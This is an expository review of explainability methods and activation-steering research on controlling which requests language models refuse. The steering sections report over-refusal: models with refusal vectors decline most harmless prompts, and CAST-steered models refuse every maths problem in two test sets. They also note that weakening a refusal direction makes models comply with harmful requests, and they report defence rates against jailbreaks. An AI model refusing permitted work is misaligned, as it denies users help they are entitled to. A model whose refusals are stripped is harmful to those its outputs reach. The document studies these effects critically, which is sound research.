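Betti numbers describe a whole boundary, but they don't explain why a bank's model turned down a particular loan applicant. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output produced after training, without changing the model. LIME, a popular method from 2016, makes small random changes to the applicant's record, gets the model's prediction for each changed version, fits a weighted sum of the features to those predictions, and uses the weights as the explanation. This explanation is local, meaning it holds only for records similar to the applicant's. A global explanation covers the whole dataset but is usually less accurate.

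A manager may want something in between, such as the four or five kinds of applicant that the model treats differently. Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, built a tree of explanations for this purpose. The method, MAME, has local explanations as its leaves and a global one as its root, with groups in between. It chooses a weight vector θᵢ for each of *n* examples to minimise

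Σᵢ [ Σ_z ψ(*x*ᵢ, *z*) ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)ᵀθᵢ )² + αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ ] + β Σ_{i<j} *w*ᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂

The first term measures how badly each explanation predicts the model's output *f* on changed versions *z* of the example *x*ᵢ. Versions closer to the original count for more, through ψ, and *g* can transform the features first. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so that each explanation mentions only a few features. The last is a penalty for differences between explanations. (The β here is a setting and has nothing to do with Betti numbers.)

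At β = 0 the examples do not affect one another, and the result is a set of LIME explanations. As β rises, the explanations move together and merge. Suppose two applicants each have a single feature, with best local weights of 2 and 4, and the objective is (θ₁ − 2)² + (θ₂ − 4)² + β|θ₁ − θ₂|. At β = 1 the weights are 2.5 and 3.5. At β = 2 they meet at 3 and stay there for any larger β. A squared penalty would bring them closer but never make them equal, so no groups would form.

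The numbers *w*ᵢⱼ determine which pairs the penalty pulls together. By default the researchers linked examples with adjacent predictions, but a user can set the numbers using specialist knowledge. They tried this on oil-well pump failures, where an expert specified which pumps should have similar explanations. Without that help, MAME had already separated pumps of the same type by manufacturer, and the expert said this matched observations in the field. This is encouraging, though an expert may accept a pattern too easily because it is familiar.

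In the user study, a stricter test, thirty data scientists from three companies acted as loan officers. None of them specialized in lending. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on 22 financial features. Each participant saw four group explanations from one of three methods, with ten people per method. Then, for each of ten applicants, they guessed the model's predicted probability of repayment and picked the most similar group. The two rival methods were Two Step, which computes LIME explanations and then clusters them, and SP-LIME, which picks a few representative local explanations.

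With MAME, participants picked the right group in about 7 trials out of 10. With the other methods they averaged fewer than 3, and random guessing would give 2.5. The mean squared error of their probability guesses was about 0.036 with MAME, much lower than with the other methods. That is a typical error of 19 percentage points, though Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues called it very low. The groups differed between methods, and the "right" one depended on each method's own feature contributions. The study therefore shows that people could use MAME's groups, which is slightly different from showing that the groups accurately reflected the model.

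### Which part of the text mattered

A language model may take a long article as input and produce a paragraph, so there is no single number to explain and no short list of features. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACL conference, adapts the approach to this case with a method called MExGen. Ramamurthy was the eighth of eleven authors.

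MExGen deletes parts of the text and uses a function called a scalarizer to measure how much the model's output changes. If MExGen has access to the model's probabilities, it can check how likely the original answer still is. Otherwise it measures how similar the new answer is to the original. In the paper's example, the model reads two sentences about Beyoncé and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the second sentence, the model replies that the answer is not in the text, and the similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.01. The simplest scoring rule would give that sentence 0.99.

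Checking every word of a long article this way takes many queries, so MExGen scores the sentences first, then splits the most important ones into words and scores again. An article of 40 sentences with 20 words each would take 800 queries word by word. Scoring the sentences takes 40 queries. Splitting the top three leaves 60 words and 37 whole sentences, so the second round takes 97 queries, for a total of 137. A more refined variant, C-LIME, deletes a few units at a time and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, with perhaps five or ten queries per unit.

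One could also just ask the model what it relied on. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had two models summarise news articles and then rank the parts of each article by importance. They deleted the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measured the effect on the output. Higher scores mean that the ranking found parts that really mattered:

| Articles | Model | Change measured by | MExGen (C-LIME) | Model's own ranking |
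|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Probabilities | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Text | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | Probabilities | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | Text | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 14.1 | 13.5 |

MExGen won every comparison, but the test favours it. MExGen finds important passages by deleting text and measuring how the output changes, and the test scores rankings the same way, with the same scalarizer. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched it on CNN/Daily Mail, and far stronger models have appeared since. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a model's explanation of its own output when a few hundred queries can check it.

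People's judgments of faithfulness were not reliable either. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on text similarity were more faithful than those based on probabilities, and 35% thought the reverse. Explanations based on probabilities had done better overall in the automated tests. The researchers acknowledged that the survey measured perceived rather than actual faithfulness.

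IBM distributes MExGen in a free toolkit, In-Context Explainability 360. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes two other methods in the toolkit. CELL looks for small changes to a prompt that would produce a different kind of response, such as one that contradicts the original. Token Highlighter uses the model's internal gradients to find the parts of a prompt that make a given reply more likely, which can help expose attempts to make a model break its safety rules. MExGen and CELL need only the model's text output, so they also work on models available only as an online service. Ramamurthy was the sixth of the toolkit paper's nine authors. Other researchers have begun to use the toolkit. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used it to run MExGen on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

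### Unstable and unfaithful explanations

LIME relies on random changes to the input, so it can give different explanations for the same applicant on two runs, or for two very similar applicants. This matters most when people act on the explanations. If a bank advises one applicant to increase her salary and a nearly identical one to reduce his, the advice doesn't explain the bank's decisions. Larger samples help, but each query to a commercial model may cost money.

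*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022; published at NeurIPS in 2023) addressed this with a method called LINEX. Dhurandhar and Ramamurthy contributed equally. The paper also proposed unidirectionality, a measure of how consistently a feature keeps its sign across repeated or neighbouring explanations. A perfectly consistent feature scores 1. If salary counts in favour of a loan in four explanations out of five and against it in one, its score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

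LINEX creates several random neighbourhoods around the example and gives each its own weight vector, with a cap on the size of every weight. The explanation is the sum of these vectors. The algorithm adjusts each vector in turn so that the sum fits that vector's neighbourhood as well as possible, and stops when no further adjustment helps. If the best total weight for salary is 3 in one neighbourhood and −1 in another, and the cap is 2, the first vector's weight goes up to 2 and the second's goes down to −2. The total is 0, so salary drops out of the explanation. If the best totals are 3 and 1, the weights settle at 2 and −1, and their sum is 1, the smaller of the two totals.

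In tests on tables, images and text, LINEX was much more stable than LIME and about equally faithful to the model. The drawback of this stability is that LINEX may leave out an important feature because its effect changes sign. For example, if a moderate dose of a drug helps and a large one harms, LINEX may leave out dose when explaining a prediction for a patient near the turning point, who needs to know that dose matters.

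In a 2024 paper on trust regions, Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues took a different approach. Using only queries to the model, their method looks for the largest box around an example in which a given explanation stays faithful to the model with high probability. A user can apply the explanation to many other cases if the box is large, but should not if it is small. The guarantee covers only the explanation's agreement with the model, so a certified explanation can still describe a biased model.

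None of these methods fully describes how a model works, and a developer could choose the altered inputs to hide bad behaviour. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggested having someone other than the developer compute the explanations, and allowing them many queries. This is feasible with MExGen because an outside examiner can choose which passages to delete and needs no access to the model's internal values.

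## Steering language models and choosing what they refuse

Since 2024 Ramamurthy has also worked on methods that change a model's internal values while it runs, mainly to control which requests it refuses.

### Hidden states and refusal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called a *hidden state* or activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

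*Activation steering* changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without retraining it. The simplest version adds a fixed vector *v* to the hidden state *h*, giving *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If *v* is a *behaviour vector* for refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that this increase was large for Llama models, moderate for Qwen and smaller for Gemma. People can also weaken a refusal direction to make a model refuse less, so this research carries some risk of misuse.

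Adding a refusal vector on every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Qwen 1.5 1.8B, a small chat model. Without the vector, the model refused 46% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones. With it, the model refused all the harmful prompts and 96% of the harmless ones. The paper's method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), adds the vector only when the prompt belongs to a chosen category. Bruce W. Lee of the University of Pennsylvania led the work as an IBM intern, and Ramamurthy was the third of seven authors. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

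### How CAST works

CAST needs a behaviour vector and a *condition vector*, which it uses to test whether a prompt is in the category. Both come from contrasting examples.

For the behaviour vector, the researchers took 100 everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They combined each with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me"), which made 10,000 contrasting pairs. They ran these through the model and averaged the hidden states over the opening words only. For the condition vector, they contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, with randomly chosen Alpaca instructions, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each prompt.

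In both cases they then subtracted the overall mean at each layer and found the first principal component, the direction along which the examples vary most. This direction captures the intended contrast only if that contrast is the largest source of variation. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that their refusal vector was imperfect and that other extraction methods might work better.

A search program then tests the condition at different layers in the first half of the model, with different thresholds and both directions of comparison (above or below the threshold). It keeps the combination with the best F1 score, which is high only if the test catches most harmful prompts and rarely flags harmless ones. The researchers chose the layers and strength for the behaviour vector by hand.

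The full update is

*h*′ = *h* + *f*( sim(*h*, proj_*c* *h*) ) α *v*

Here proj_*c* *h* is the part of *h* that lies along the condition vector *c*, and sim is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. The function *f* is 1 if the similarity is above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose *c* = (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. For *h* = (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6, so CAST steers. With α = 2 and *v* = (0, 1), the new hidden state is (3, 6). For *h* = (1, 4), the similarity is 1/√17, about 0.24, so CAST leaves the hidden state unchanged.

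The state (−3, 4) would also score 0.6, because the similarity measures only how closely *h* follows the line through *c*, in either direction. Harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones at some layers and lower at others, so the search has to choose whether CAST steers above or below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3, CAST steers when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048. In practice, the researchers apply tanh, which compresses large values, to the projection before computing the similarity.

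The formula combines two steps. The model tests the condition once, at an early layer (layer 15 in Hermes 2 Pro), while it processes the prompt. If the test is positive, it adds the behaviour vector at later layers (17 to 24 in Hermes 2 Pro) for every token it generates.

### Refusal rates and rules

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from a benchmark called Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones:

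| Model | Unsteered | Refusal vector always added | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |

For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

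The test was fairly easy. The harmless prompts were obviously harmless requests, such as "Create two questions related to computer networking". The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on prompts from Sorry-Bench, so some of the test prompts probably closely resembled training prompts. The scoring was also generous. A reply counted as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "harm", "illegal" and "consequences", so a harmful answer with a warning attached could be counted as a refusal. The same scoring applies to all three columns, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

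The researchers also made condition vectors for five narrower categories: hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice. A developer can combine these into rules such as "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse", and each condition can have its own layer and threshold. Reversing the comparison gives "if the prompt is not about health, refuse", which suits a health assistant. Such rules also worked on categories absent from training, such as gambling and financial advice. They worked best when the permitted category was very different from the others. Restricting a model to legal opinions, which a business might want to do, was less effective than restricting it to hate speech.

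### Independent tests of CAST

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *PatchBench*. They took harmful prompts that each model had answered and generated close variants. Some variants were still harmful, while others were harmless but shared the original's wording or structure. They also tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after CAST | Similar harmless prompts not refused, before and after | Change in MMLU score (points) |
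|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1% → 82.5% | 98.6% → 82.4% | −3.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 67.5% | 99.2% → 91.4% | −1.16 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 |

With CAST, Llama refused 29% of the similar harmless prompts, up from 3%, a problem that its MMLU score did not reveal. CAST was still much more selective than adding the refusal vector to every prompt, which led to refusals of 33 to 72% of these prompts. Canesse and colleagues used only 50 source prompts per model in this test and cautioned that steering methods are sensitive to their settings.

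In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared CAST with their own method, which learns to leave hidden states almost unchanged on harmless prompts. Against seven kinds of jailbreak (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), CAST raised the average defence rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 48% to 81% and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 21% to 67%. But with CAST, all three models they tested scored zero on two sets of maths problems, because the problems set off the condition and the models refused to answer. Without CAST, Qwen had solved 67% of one set and 96% of the other.

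Sheng and colleagues set up CAST themselves while promoting a competing method, and a score of zero suggests settings that a careful user would have changed. But the user would have to think of testing CAST on maths to find the problem. If the condition vector comes from a contrast between harmful requests and everyday instructions, a maths problem resembles neither, and its similarity to that vector could fall on either side of the threshold.

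The opposite failure also occurs in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), where CAST's condition often prevented steering when the goal was to reduce toxic text, so toxicity fell only a little, especially in Gemma 2 2B. CAST also worsened general knowledge and fluency on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, though it did better on the 7-billion version. Lee and colleagues had warned that the method is "highly sensitive" to its settings. Useful thresholds when testing for harm were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

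The behaviour vector can also be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the contrasting examples agree on a direction and form well-separated groups. A developer can check both conditions before deployment. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), which studies similar measures, reports that such findings dampened early optimism about steering vectors. The benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) showed that steering gets worse as the goal becomes more specific. The benchmark did not cover safety-critical uses, but this result is a reason for caution about detailed rules.

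### Steering with prompts

Most people cannot access a model's hidden states, so they can only steer it by writing instructions. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measured how far instructions can shift a model's apparent personality and values. Ramamurthy was the third of eleven authors, and the paper appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025. The team was interested in pluralism, the idea that AI should be able to represent the values of many groups instead of one average preference.

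The benchmark places *k* statements of principle in the model's instructions, such as "It's important to treat other people with kindness and respect". It then shows the model other statements about the same trait and asks whether it would say them. The yes-or-no answers give a profile, a probability distribution for how often the model displays the trait. The index for steering upward is

γ⁺ = [ *W*(*p*, *p̂*⁺) − *W*(*p*ₖ⁺, *p̂*⁺) ] / *W*(*p̂*⁺, *p̂*⁻)

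where *p* is the original profile and *p*ₖ⁺ the steered one. The profiles *p̂*⁺ and *p̂*⁻ are those of a model whose every answer displays or opposes the trait, and *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one distribution must move to become the other. A matching index γ⁻ covers steering downward.

As a simplified example, with single percentages in place of distributions, suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time without steering, 90% when steered upward and 30% when steered downward. Then γ⁺ = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and γ⁻ = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. However strongly the model responded to steering, γ⁺ could not exceed 0.2, because 80% of its answers were already agreeable.

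With one steering statement, Meta's Llama 3 8B had average steerability indices of 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 for IBM's Granite 7B. Miehling and colleagues concluded that many models have limited steerability because their starting behaviour is skewed and they move more easily in one direction than the other. The two indices add up to the gap between the upward and downward steered profiles, as a share of the full range. This gap is 0.78 for Llama, which is large, and 0.21 for Granite. Much of Llama's asymmetry may just reflect its starting behaviour.

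All six were small models from 2024, and the more advanced ones were easier to steer, so the results are a poor guide to current models. The researchers also acknowledged that yes-or-no answers may not match what a model does in open conversation, and that the benchmark covers only one trait and one prompt at a time.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods for steering two Gemma models, measuring how strongly each brought out a chosen concept and what else it changed. No activation steering method brought out the concept more strongly than their main prompting method without causing more side effects. When they switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the intended effect mostly survived on the smaller model, but the replies strayed further from the user's instruction with 11 of the 13 methods they reported,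 including prompting.

They did not test CAST, and bringing out a concept is a different task from refusing a request. Lee and colleagues found that telling a model to answer only one category of prompt worked less well than CAST for most categories. It is therefore still unclear whether instructions or steering work better for refusal. Yang and colleagues still saw a use for activation steering because its strength can be adjusted.

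Some side effects of steering are hard to anticipate. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, found that steering models to make up fewer facts also shifted their political views, which a developer who measured only factual errors would not notice. The shift was up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

### AI Steerability 360

IBM's AI Steerability 360 toolkit helps developers compare steering methods and look for such side effects. Miehling and colleagues sort the methods by where they intervene:

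- Input methods change the prompt.
- Structural methods change the model's weights or architecture, for example by fine-tuning.
- State methods change hidden states or attention, the weighting that determines how much each token draws on the others.
- Output methods change how the model picks its words.

A developer can combine several methods in one pipeline. On a truthfulness test, for example, combining an attention method with an output method could balance truthful and informative answers better than either method did alone.

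The toolkit breaks activation steering into four parts. An *estimator* learns the vector from data, a *selector* chooses the layers, a *transform* applies the change, and a *gate* determines at each step whether to apply it. In CAST, the estimator calculates the principal component, the transform adds α*v*, and the gate tests the condition. The gates in three older methods in the toolkit are always open, so those methods steer on every prompt.

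Miehling and colleagues demonstrated the benchmarking tools by asking Qwen 2.5 1.5B to follow checkable instructions, such as using no commas. They steered it with PASTA, which increases the model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt, and raised the strength from 5 to 30. Beyond about 10 to 15, reply quality kept falling and the model also got worse at following the instructions. These numbers apply to one attention method on one small model, and methods that add a vector to hidden states use a different scale. Developers should test a range of strengths, because steering too strongly can weaken the behavior it is meant to improve.

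The toolkit runs on Hugging Face's transformers library, which is slow, so large tests of side effects are often impractical. It cannot automatically find the best settings, and users may fail to measure a behaviour that steering has changed. Miehling and colleagues also acknowledged that people could use the toolkit to make models comply with harmful requests, but argued that such misuse already happens and that better understanding helps to counter it.

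### Whose rules a model should follow

CAST and the toolkit do not settle who should decide what a model refuses. *Alignment Studio* (2024), by Achintalwar and colleagues including Ramamurthy, argues that the developers of each application should be able to align the model to the rules of their own organisation or community. Companies that build models usually train them to follow norms that most people share, but a bank, a hospital and a community group have their own rules, which can conflict with one another.

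In the proposed system, framers turn policy documents into training examples, instructors train the model on them and handle conflicts between rules, and auditors test the result. The running example is a company chatbot that must follow the firm's business conduct guidelines. Padhi, Ramamurthy and colleagues developed the first step in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024). They used a language model to generate training data from ordinary documents and aligned Mistral 7B to the values in those documents, so people did not have to write and label examples.

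The weakest point of the argument is that an organisation's rules may be bad. Auditors who test a model against a company's policy can show that the model breaks the policy, but not that the policy is unfair to customers or staff. A community's documents may also reflect the views of whoever wrote them. In the toolkit paper, Miehling and colleagues conceded that it is not yet clear who should set the target of steering.

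### Agents as whole systems

All these methods act on a single model. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues argued that this focus is too narrow for AI agents, which use tools, act on their surroundings and work with people and other agents. A group of fairly simple agents may do things that none of them can do alone. An agent that acts and observes the results may also learn about cause and effect in ways that testing the model by itself would not reveal. They concluded that developers who study only individual models will underestimate the abilities and risks of the whole system.

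This is plausible, and the side effects of steering give a similar reason to look beyond the intended target. But the paper is a position paper that draws its mechanisms from other fields. It offers no worked-out theory to predict which abilities will emerge from a given set of agents, or how large the underestimate is, so developers who test the whole system still won't know which abilities to test for.
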